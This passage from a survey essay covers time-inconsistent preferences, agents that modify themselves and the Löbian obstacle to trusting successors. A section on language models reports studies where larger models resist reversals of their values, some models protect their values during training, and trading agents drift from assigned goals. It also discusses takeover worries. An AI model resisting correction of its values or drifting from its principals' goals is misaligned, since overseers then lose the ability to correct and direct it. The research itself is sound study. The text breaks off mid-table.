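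δ = ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that anyone could lose, 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent has at most 10 units to lose. The overlooked loss can reach 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 steps and the full 10 after 66. An agent that discounts more steeply can go wrong sooner. With γ at 0.5, everything may be lost after 8 steps.

The agent never gives up more than 0.01 by its own calculation at the start. But its builders may care about the distant future and have given the agent a discount factor only because long-range planning takes too much computation. In that case, the agent's small mistakes today can ruin what they wanted it to do later.

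Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect optimisers with slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience, and these mistakes don't grow in this way. If the agent's goals are off by up to 0.01 per step and γ is again 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 units from any point on, however long it runs. It always takes the best action by its almost-correct goals and won't swap them for worse ones, though this goal preservation also makes the remaining error hard to correct.

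These results are for the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They also leave out any means for people to correct the agent along the way. They suggest studying agents that know about their own mistakes. Such an agent might be more reluctant to modify itself, but it could also make mistakes in reasoning about them.

### Freezing a discount function

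Even if a hyperbolic discounter never changes its utility function, its later selves may make choices that it would reject now. The formula stays the same, but the rewards get closer, so on Tuesday the agent prefers the reward of 16 that it rejected on Monday. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that such an agent would regard its future selves as, in some sense, other agents. It might therefore change its utility function to influence how they behave, which is the reason Omohundro gave in his third exception.

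They propose replacing the weight 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m)

where t is still the delay from the present and m is the number of periods since the agent made the change. If the agent changes its formula on Monday, m is 0 that day and nothing looks different. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/(1 + 0 + 1) = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/(1 + 1 + 1) = 10, just as they were on Monday. The agent waits.

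The new formula ties each weight to a calendar date, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. It also does more than cancelling the 16 would, because it covers every future choice, including those the agent hasn't thought of. Unlike a resolute agent, an agent with frozen weights prefers to wait.

But freezing the weights protects only the preferences of the self that freezes them, including that self's bias towards its own present. If the agent waits until Tuesday to freeze them, m is 0 on Tuesday and the agent takes the 16.

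The same is true of the three-day stock of 110 units. If the agent freezes its weights on day one, it consumes 60, 30 and 20 units, as the first self wanted. If it had frozen them a day earlier, the weights on the three days would have been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and it would have consumed about 51, 34 and 25 units. There is no reason to prefer one day over the other. An agent with frozen weights also becomes more patient each day. At first it gives tomorrow half of today's weight, but thirty days after the change it gives tomorrow 97 per cent.

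Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent can't be content to let its later self choose differently, because if it preferred its future preferences, it would already hold them. This seems hasty. An agent could care about its later selves the way Schelling's traveller did when asking for a television, and still let them make their own choices.

Miller and Yampolskiy also list several practical reasons for an agent to leave its discount function alone. Its designers may have blocked such changes. The change may take time it would rather spend elsewhere. It may dislike changing itself, or find that a preference it would like to lose is linked to others it wants to keep. Or it may have another way to constrain its later self, such as making that self less intelligent or less informed so that it defers to the earlier self's judgement. This works only if the earlier self can say in advance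 what to do in most situations, and a less capable self may make bad decisions in the rest.

The formula also needs a clock to measure elapsed time. According to the theory of relativity, less time passes for a fast traveller than for someone who stays at home. Suppose an agent freezes its weights and sends a copy on a fast journey. When the copy returns, 30 days have passed at home and 10 on board. Both are then offered 16 units that day or 17 the next. The agent at home multiplies the 17 by 31/32, which gives about 16.5, and waits. The copy uses the same formula but multiplies the 17 by 11/12, which gives about 15.6, and takes the 16.

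Few designers will need to worry about this soon. Miller and Yampolskiy's simpler advice is to give an agent time-consistent preferences from the start.

### Gandhi and the pills

An agent that would refuse to abandon its values all at once might still give them up a little at a time. In a thought experiment that the blogger Scott Alexander popularised, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, for the reason Omohundro gave. He is then offered a large payment to take a milder pill that would make him only 1 per cent more willing to kill. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he takes the pill. When he gets the same offer again, he minds killing slightly less than he did the first time.

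Suppose each payment is worth 1 unit and the original Gandhi counts the harm of the nth pill as n/30, so that each pill is a little more dangerous than the last. After n pills, he gives any further harm only (100 − n) per cent of its original weight. The original Gandhi would want to stop at 30 pills, because the harm of the 31st would exceed the payment. But after taking 30, he counts the harm of the next as only 0.7 × 31/30, or about 0.72, and accepts. The harm of each later pill also seems smaller to him than the payment, so he takes all 100.

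| Pills taken | Payments | Harm, as the original Gandhi sees it | Result for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 15.5 | +14.5 |
| 44 | 44 | 33 | +11 |
| 100 | 100 | 168.3 | −68.3 |

If Gandhi foresees what his later selves will do, he stops at 44 pills by backward induction. At that point he realises that if he took one more he would not stop until 63, which is too many even by his weakened standards. Stopping at 44 is much better than taking them all, but it depends on dozens of successive Gandhis all reasoning correctly.

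A fixed line is a safer remedy. Before the first pill, Gandhi could decide to stop at 30 and leave a deposit with a friend, who will give it away if he takes a 31st. After 30 pills, he would see at most about 1.8 units to gain from continuing, so a deposit worth 2 units is enough to stop him. Where he draws the line matters less than having one. Stopping at 25 would leave the original Gandhi only about 0.3 units worse off, and he may find a round number easier to defend, for the same reason that Ainslie thought "no alcohol" a better rule than "not too much". But he has to draw the line early, because after 30 pills he would put it at 42 or 43.

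The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the changes an agent makes to itself, and here somebody pays Gandhi to make them. Gandhi also can't take the money and choose his next self freely, as an agent in that model could, because each pill changes how he will judge the next one.

### What researchers have measured in language models

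A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can't usually rewrite itself in these ways, but researchers can ask it what it prefers and watch whether it keeps to a goal. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

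To measure discounting, researchers offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From the answers, they worked out how much money after each delay the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among models whose answers were consistent enough to analyse, hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better.

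These answers show a discount curve, but they don't show that a model would change its mind, because the researchers asked about different delays from a single point in time. Such answers can be poor predictors of later reversals, as Halevy's results with students show. The choices were also about hypothetical money, for which people show less present bias than for other rewards. *Utility Engineering* interprets the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape alone doesn't establish this. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbolic discounter gives a reward five years away a weight of about 0.016, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 a month gives it 0.55.

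The same study tested how models regard changes to their own values. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described a future in which it would reverse the ranking. They then measured how much the model liked or disliked that future, and whether it disliked larger reversals more. Larger models were less willing to accept large reversals. Omohundro's argument predicts this pattern, but a model might also give such answers because it has learned from human writing that people dislike the idea of having their values changed.

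When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Stated preferences therefore predict other answers to some degree, but this test doesn't show whether a model would act on them. *Utility Engineering* cautions that the results don't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values, though other experiments have found some models acting to protect their existing values during training.

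The researchers also rewrote Llama-3.1-8B's preferences by training it on the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens. The training raised its rate of agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Developers can change stated preferences without much difficulty, at least in a small model.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave the model the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The emails might include complaints about poor returns, for example, and the articles might describe competitors'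 success.

The drift score is the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. Shares of 80 and 60 per cent, for example, give a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random variations. When the instructions simply stated the goal, models meant to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those meant to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A score of 0.93 means that, under pressure, the model invested at most 7 per cent of its budget in line with its goal.

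Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions called the goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. This suggests that some of the drift came from how the models interpreted their job. A human fund manager who kept getting complaints from stakeholders might reasonably conclude that the fund's aims had changed, just as Read and van Leeuwen's participants may have changed their snacks because they learned how hungry they were. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short chunks of text) in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some extent.

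Another test checked whether a model would keep pursuing a temporary goal after it had served its purpose, like the miser who starts saving for a purchase and never makes it. The model was instructed, for example, to make profits until its fund reached a certain size and then to cut emissions. It had to detect when the fund reached that size, then sell its old stocks and buy different ones. The longer it had spent on the temporary goal, the worse it did at switching back.

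Arike and colleagues found that drift went along with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the model's context got longer. A model that has bought oil shares for many quarters may keep buying them because the record is full of such purchases. Buying the wrong shares out of something like habit would produce the same scores as a change of goal. The scores therefore don't show that the models had come to value profit for its own sake, and the researchers make no claims about the models' internal states.

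These four models date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the earlier study's code, reports that pressure from an agent's context can still undermine its goals. GPT-4o is the only model for which we have both a discount curve and drift scores, but we can't use them to tell whether its stated preferences predict its conduct, because the curve describes preferences it expressed as its own, while in the trading runs it was pursuing a goal that someone else had given it a few pages earlier in its context.

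## 2013–2026: When an agent can trust a more capable successor

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent will pick a successor that serves its goals if it can foresee what each possible successor would do. But an agent can't foresee what a more capable successor would do. If a chess program could predict every move of a stronger program, it would already play as well as the stronger one. Shared values don't solve the problem, because a successor with the same goals can still fail to achieve them by reasoning badly, and the present agent can't check reasoning it can't follow.

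In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that an agent has to judge a smarter successor by general facts about how it reasons. The usual expected utility calculations don't capture this, because they work out the successor's choice in every situation in advance. Fallenstein and Soares thought the best available model was an agent that acts on mathematical proofs, although they didn't expect real machines to rely entirely on proof. Such an agent might be sure that whatever its successor proves is true, without knowing what the successor will prove.

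### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, had already studied agents that approve successors with much the same design and similar goals, which in turn approve similar successors. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the most straightforward version, an agent that trusts its own reasoning still can't accept an exact copy of itself.

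James Payor gives a small example in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). A program must decide either whether to accept some chocolate or whether to accept another program as its successor. Its designers want the program and all its successors to accept the chocolate. Call a program safe if it accepts the chocolate and so does every other program in every chain of successors that starts with it. The program accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe.

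Now offer the program a copy of itself. The copy will accept any program Y that it can prove safe. To show that the copy is safe, the original therefore has to show, for every Y, that

if this proof system proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe.

Given a particular Y and a proof, the original could check the proof and agree. But it has to approve the copy before it knows which programs the copy will meet, so it needs the general statement.

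In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove "if I can prove S, then S" only when it can already prove S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out that a proof system can therefore trust itself only about statements it can already prove. Suppose the successor, Y, refuses chocolate. The original agent can prove that Y is unsafe. If it could also prove "if I can prove Y is safe, then Y is safe," then by Löb's theorem it could prove that Y is safe. It would then have proved a contradiction, from which it could prove anything.

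The short proof of Löb's theorem starts by assuming that a system proves "if S is provable, then S". Logicians have a standard way to construct a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

1. If L were provable, the system could check the proof and so prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this gives S.
2. The system can go through step 1 on its own, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
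3. By assumption, it also proves "if S is provable, then S". Joining the two gives "if L is provable, then S".
4. But that is L, so the system has now proved L. It can check this proof too, and S follows.

None of these steps depends on whether S is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can still trust a system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the sequence ends. Starting higher only delays this, and an agent that began with T₁₀₀₀ and replaced itself every day would reach T₀ in less than three years. Each successor would also be able to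 prove less than its maker, even though it was built to be an improvement.

### Repairs and their costs

With Payor's repair, the program has to show that a proof of safety will exist whenever a later program accepts a successor, rather than show now that all later programs will accept the chocolate. Under the new definition, a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. The program accepts only successors that it can prove good, so it meets the second condition automatically and can accept its own copy.

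Designers who trust the proof system can follow the chain and conclude that every program in it will accept the chocolate. The program can't draw that conclusion itself because it still can't prove that its proofs are reliable. It also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts a program after proving only that a proof of that program's goodness exists, without finding the proof. Payor calls the repair brittle and notes that someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

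The repair also depends on the kind of goal. In the chocolate example, each program can accept chocolate as soon as someone offers it. Suppose instead that the goal is for somebody to press a button one day, and that a program counts as good if it presses the button or hands over only to a provably good successor. A program that always hands over to its own copy passes this test. We can prove that it is good if it is provably good, so by Löb's theorem it is provably good. But if every program hands over, nobody ever presses the button. Researchers at MIRI call a closely related problem the procrastination paradox. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which waits forever for a growing reward, also never acts, but here the preferences are consistent and the problem is how the agent trusts its successors.

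Another approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then decides whether to accept each of the successor's judgements as it arrives, which is easier than vouching for all of them at once. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. Those parts could then never improve, though they may be the ones that most need to.

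One could also change the logic. Löb's proof needs self-referential sentences and three rules about an agent's knowledge: the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows that it knows what it knows, and it knows whatever its logic can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief therefore become inconsistent when they describe agents that reason about themselves, and offers two logics that don't. Any logic that keeps self-trust and avoids the inconsistency has to restrict self-reference or at least one of the rules. The agent then loses some ability to reason about itself, which seems less serious for a model of human thinking than for a machine that has to certify its own replacement.

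*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues against basing trust on proof. An agent's proofs about the world start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable, so they are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good reason not to build agents that insist on proof, but the problem of trust remains. An agent that calculates probabilities must also decide how far to rely on a successor's calculations when it can't follow them.

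### Trusting a later self's probabilities

Probabilities make self-trust easier. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recall in *Understanding Trust* (2025). An agent can be 99 per cent confident in its later self's conclusions without claiming to have proved anything, and it can change its mind.

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that for any finite set of its own axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that those axioms are consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so this looks like excellent evidence that there is none. But ZFC can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), because it would have to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that estimates instead of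 proving. It could estimate from this evidence that ZFC is consistent, and withdraw the estimate if somebody found a contradiction. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such a reasoner from trusting itself, though this is a conjecture about a method that nobody has fully worked out.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method with a proven form of self-trust. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner hasn't had time to settle. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple computer programs place bets. The method sets the prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This replaces an older standard, which required that no bookmaker be able to offer a rational agent a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. Demski and colleagues explain that the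 old standard assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, which is hard to make sense of when what the agent lacks is time to think.

Roughly, for a statement X and a later date,

probability now of X, given that the later probability will be p ≈ p.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some distant digit of π is a 7. If it learns only that next Friday, after more calculation, it will put the chance at 90 per cent, it should raise its estimate to about 90 per cent now, even if it couldn't follow Friday's calculation. If the agent used its probabilities as prices for bets, and today's prices regularly differed from what it expected Friday's to be, a trading program could profit by buying on one day and selling on the other.

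This result comes closer than the proof-based models to trusting a more capable successor, because Friday's self has had longer to think. But it guarantees only that errors eventually die out, not when, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. It also applies only to the same method running for longer, not to a successor that works differently. And it covers only what the later self believes, while an agent deciding whether to hand over control also needs to know whether it will approve of what the later self does.

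### A plan that learning overturns

A later self can have the same values, reason perfectly and still abandon the plan. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads.

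Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin lands heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing in return, so you would rather refuse.

The plan was to pay if the coin landed heads, and you have only learned that it did. Your earlier self foresaw this exact situation and still wanted you to pay, so the news would not have made your earlier self drop the plan. This differs from learning that the person who promised Wednesday's 30 units is going bankrupt, which would have changed your earlier self's plan.

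Learning doesn't usually cause such conflicts, because what an agent would do after one observation has no effect on what happens after another. The best overall plan is then to respond to each observation in the way that is best for it separately. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) keeps an agent consistent in the usual way, by fixing its lifetime and choosing the act with the highest value after every possible history. In the mugging, an agent following this method refuses after heads. A sophisticated agent foresees its refusal and expects to gain nothing from the game, so it would pay up to $45 beforehand for a way to bind itself.

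*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version of the case that uses cards and doesn't need a perfect predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating what he believes.

If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. So before the draw she wants to keep her card hidden, but once she holds a low card she wants to show it. Her preference changes in this way even if the other player does nothing more than understand her well.

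### Choosing as if one hadn't looked

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered beforehand that it might face its present situation. He called this updateless decision theory, because the agent doesn't update the probabilities it uses to compare its options. An agent that follows the theory pays when the coin lands heads, and if Alice follows it, she hides her low card.

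*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that the agent must change ordinary choice in two ways. It must choose a rule for responding to observations, instead of a single act, and it must set aside what it has observed when it compares rules. If it makes only the first change, then after heads it will compare rules given that the coin landed heads, find that the rule of paying costs $10, and refuse to pay.

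*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that agents that choose rules in this way outperform agents that don't whenever the two would act differently. An updateless agent can always adopt the rule of responding to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent can't always act as an updateless one does. For example, if a blackmailer is about to steal an ordinary agent's source code, the agent would pay for a way to commit itself to refusing blackmail. An updateless agent doesn't need to pay, because the blackmailer can see from its code that it will refuse. But "outperform" here means doing better on average, as judged by the self that hasn't yet observed anything, and the self that sees heads still loses $10.

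Updateless choice resembles McClennen's resolute choice, since both agents do what was best beforehand without any outside constraint. But a resolute agent must have adopted a plan, while an updateless agent pays even if it had never heard of the game before the coin landed, because it only asks what it would have planned. A resolute agent also acts against its present preferences. An updateless agent doesn't have to, because it still scores its options by the probabilities it started with and so prefers paying to refusing even after heads. In this respect it resembles Miller and Yampolskiy's agent with frozen discount weights.

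The usual defence of resoluteness is weaker here. McClennen's argument works best when every self gains, but the self that sees heads only loses. Paying also fails Gauthier's test, which drinking the toxin passed, because an agent that pays after heads is $10 worse off than if it had never committed. To defend paying, we have to count $100 the agent knows it will never get. Demski and colleagues compare updateless choice to maximising the total welfare of one's possible selves, which is much like Pettigrew's weighted average with probabilities as the weights. Critics can reply that only the self who pays actually exists.

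An updateless agent can make credible deterrent threats, because it would carry them out if committing to them was worthwhile beforehand. If deterrence fails, the agent retaliates even though this no longer prevents anything. Kavka thought that a government could have no reason to retaliate at that point.

Updateless choice also removes only one source of inconsistency. An agent that ignores the result of a coin toss can still recalculate its discount weights as a reward gets closer, and a hyperbolic agent that never updated its beliefs would still take the 16 on Tuesday.

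A more practical objection is that the agent acts on the beliefs of a self that knew less. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless choice needs an earlier self that can foresee every situation and work out the best response to it. A machine that keeps improving starts out unable to do either. This reverses the problem of trust, because the more capable self now defers to the less capable one.

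Demski and colleagues show that the theory doesn't always require the agent to ignore evidence. Suppose the coin in the mugging may be biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would have done after seeing those tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If you estimate 95 per cent, for example, paying would lose $4.50 on average, so you should refuse. But suppose the predictor averages over everything you might have seen, and rewards you according to how often you would have paid. Then you should pay whatever the practice tosses show, as if the coin were fair. So an updateless agent uses what it has learned unless doing so would leave it worse off in another possible world.

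### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

If a decision theory recommends switching to another theory, it is flawed by its own standards. An ordinary agent about to meet Nesov's predictor would rewrite itself so that it would pay. Demski and colleagues ask whether an updateless agent would ever want to change itself. On their definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other.

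The answer depends on whether the agent chooses its responses separately or together. In Dai's original version, it chooses them separately. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the first press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance that it chooses red in the other round is above two in three, its best choice in this round is red. So it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose all its responses together.

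With that correction, the proof is almost immediate. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is another plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification. A robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so, then act as the rewired robot would. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation and so never has to trust a later self to work something out.

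They therefore prove a similar theorem for the original version. If the agent could force its later self to respond in a certain way, it could at best force the response that is best overall. It gains nothing by doing so if it knows the later self will choose that response anyway. The agent needs to know only the rule its later self will follow, not its actual choice, which is how Fallenstein and Soares thought trust in a smarter successor had to work.

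The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one response and can't set off further modifications. The agent must not face traps like the one with the buttons. It must also value its later self's unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost breaks the principle they wanted to respect. A less capable agent would usually have only a rough idea of how well a more capable one will do.

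To drop that assumption, they would need a theory of updateless choice for agents that learn by reasoning as well as by observing. They suggest building one on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early probabilities are a poor guide to what it should commit to. The agent would also have to weigh every belief state it might later reach, and a full description of one is much longer than any statement the agent can yet assign a probability to. Demski and colleagues describe a construction by Sam Eisenstat that may solve this length problem, and conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a better theorem.

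Demski described the state of the work in *understanding trust project update* in January 2026. In *Communication & Trust*, a follow-up paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, whereas earlier work treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. This is more realistic because a robot can damage its circuits by walking into a wall, but Demski calls the advance incremental. In *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, he writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another, and that even an agent trusting itself is a difficult case.

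*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated research note, tries to weaken the assumption about the later self's choice. If the agent undervalues that choice by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. The note then argues that, under further conditions, these errors shrink to zero on average as the agent learns. Even if the argument is right, large errors could still happen occasionally, and a single one could lead the agent to change itself permanently. Demski and colleagues had already warned that an agent can't learn from experience how good permanent changes are, because it never sees all their consequences.

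## How far aligning a future self resembles aligning another agent

Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest divides the income each year. He cares about all his brothers, but not equally. Everyone knows that he will die next and that the brother who takes over will have different favourites. Strotz thought the oldest might put the income into an irrevocable trust, or give extra now to the brothers who will be out of favour later.

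The second method works less well than it seems to. Suppose the oldest has 80 units to give his two younger brothers this year and wants them to end up with equal amounts. Next year the middle brother will have 120 units to divide, and he wants to end up with twice as much as the youngest.

| What the oldest does | Middle brother's total | Youngest brother's total |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each of them 40 | 133 | 67 |
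| Gives the middle one 20 and the youngest 60 | 133 | 67 |
| Gives the youngest all 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Gives each 40 and puts next year's income in trust for them equally | 100 | 100 |

When the youngest brother receives a moderate gift, the middle brother cancels it out by giving him less the next year. Similarly, paying extra into a pension achieves little if a nearer future self responds by saving less elsewhere.

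Strotz used the example of the brothers to argue that we can't judge a plan over time by asking what the consumer wants, because there is no single consumer. He tentatively suggested that people should be free to bind themselves as long as the binding starts a couple of years later, so that no tempting date is close when they choose it. This rule suits a person whose selves differ only in their distance from a reward. But it would also have let Parfit's young Russian sign away his land, even though his younger and older selves disagreed about what mattered.

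Demski and Garrabrant use the term "robust delegation" for both aligning a future self and aligning another agent. It covers a human building an AI system to help with human goals, an agent ensuring that its future selves serve its present goals, and an AI system building a more intelligent successor. They also compare it to royal succession. In each case, the first agent may be unable to say exactly what it wants, and it has to let the second act in ways it can't foresee, or it would have to do all the work itself.

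Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. An agent is part of the world, and its future self is another part that its present actions affect. In a comment on their *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant adds that the two feel different to people because it is much easier for us to change ourselves over time than to clone ourselves and change the clone. He doesn't think this difference is fundamental.

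But Demski and Garrabrant also say that anyone who builds another agent faces the problem of value loading (getting the right goals into the agent) more directly. A person who wakes up tomorrow will probably still love their children without having written this down. So although the difference isn't fundamental in theory, it may still make aligning another agent much harder than aligning a future self.

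*Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) reverses the comparison by applying the idea of a divided self to AI agents. Economists who study delegation usually assume that the party delegating has a single set of wishes. Schrage draws on Schelling to argue that a person giving orders to an AI agent is several parties, so we have to ask which of them a faithful agent would serve.

### Machines and descendants

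The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI with other values should be equally worried about their human descendants. In his comment on *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a reply to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he copied one of their warnings about AI and replaced the machines with "descendants". The warning still made sense, since descendants could also be more capable than we are and want different things. As change speeds up, people see more of it in their lifetimes, and old people have to live among younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Hanson used "value totalitarians" for those who would hold back growth until they could control later generations' values.

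In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson predicts that economic and technological change will become more than fifty times faster within about a century, and that culture will keep pace. At fifty times the speed, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty years. He grants that a single AI that rapidly improved itself and took over would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it had overtaken. This concession seems important because people who can no longer earn a living depend on others to respect what they own.

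Some readers of Hanson's 2012 comment objected that we could also call a computer virus our descendant, and that he needed to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. One pointed out that human generations have differed about gods and enemies, but the young have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. Another distinguished AI from emulations, which are software copies of human brains, because an emulation would start with human values, whereas someone has to get values into an AI.

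Robin Hanson argues that we align children with our values by pressing them to act as if they share those values until they do. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* thinks this works only because the structure of the human brain limits what a child can become. Another commenter answers that language models already learn by imitating people, so the question is whether imitation will keep working, which the comparison with children can't settle.

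They also disagree about how much human values have changed. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two conversations Hanson had about this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that most ancient people would, on reflection, endorse most of our values. Hanson listed things ancient people would miss, such as worship of their gods and respect for elders. The researcher Katja Grace suggested that core values, such as happiness, have stayed much the same. Hanson saw no principled way to decide which values are core. Someone might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survives, or of hip hop if music survives, or even of music if people still enjoy something similarly difficult and expressive. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

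Hanson also asks why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what to become, as we did. The usual argument for letting them is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024) that almost any creature is glad nobody gave it different values, including one that wants to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they had left our values alone. Aristotle would be glad if we could have persuaded him that slavery is wrong. But Hanson holds that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, the Greeks might be horrified by our values even on reflection, and it is unclear why we should copy their restraint.

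In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith extends a worry about AI to other people and then to a person's own later self. Some researchers argue that a very powerful agent with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless future, because values that agree in ordinary cases diverge in extreme ones. If they are right, other people's values would be dangerous too, and so would your own after you had read a book or fallen in love. You could trust the future only to your present self, which Carlsmith calls the "Self-Right-Now".

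Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and questions many of its assumptions, but he uses it to shift attention from values to power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can impose their will on all the rest. But he warns that a balance of power among many AIs would not protect humans who had no power.

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) makes a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says their argument proves too much, because it would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training. A commenter on the post replies with an analogy. Most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin it, but engineers can still improve an engine because they choose their changes.

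This answers the charge that the argument rules out all change, but not Hanson's point that nobody chooses most cultural change either. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to freeze present values. In *Why Don't You Care About the Values of Any Entities Other Than Humans?*, an online supplement to the book, they call a future with frozen values "outright dystopian" and say that humanity should build superintelligent AI one day, once it knows how to choose a good starting point. Hanson has come to see cultural drift as a problem that needs solving. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he is a little more hopeful about it if human-level AI or emulations arrive before our civilisation falls.

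### Setting the two cases side by side

None of these writers compares a later self with a built agent feature by feature. The following comparison is an inference from their arguments and from the research on self-control.

| | Later self | Agent that somebody builds |
|---|---|---|
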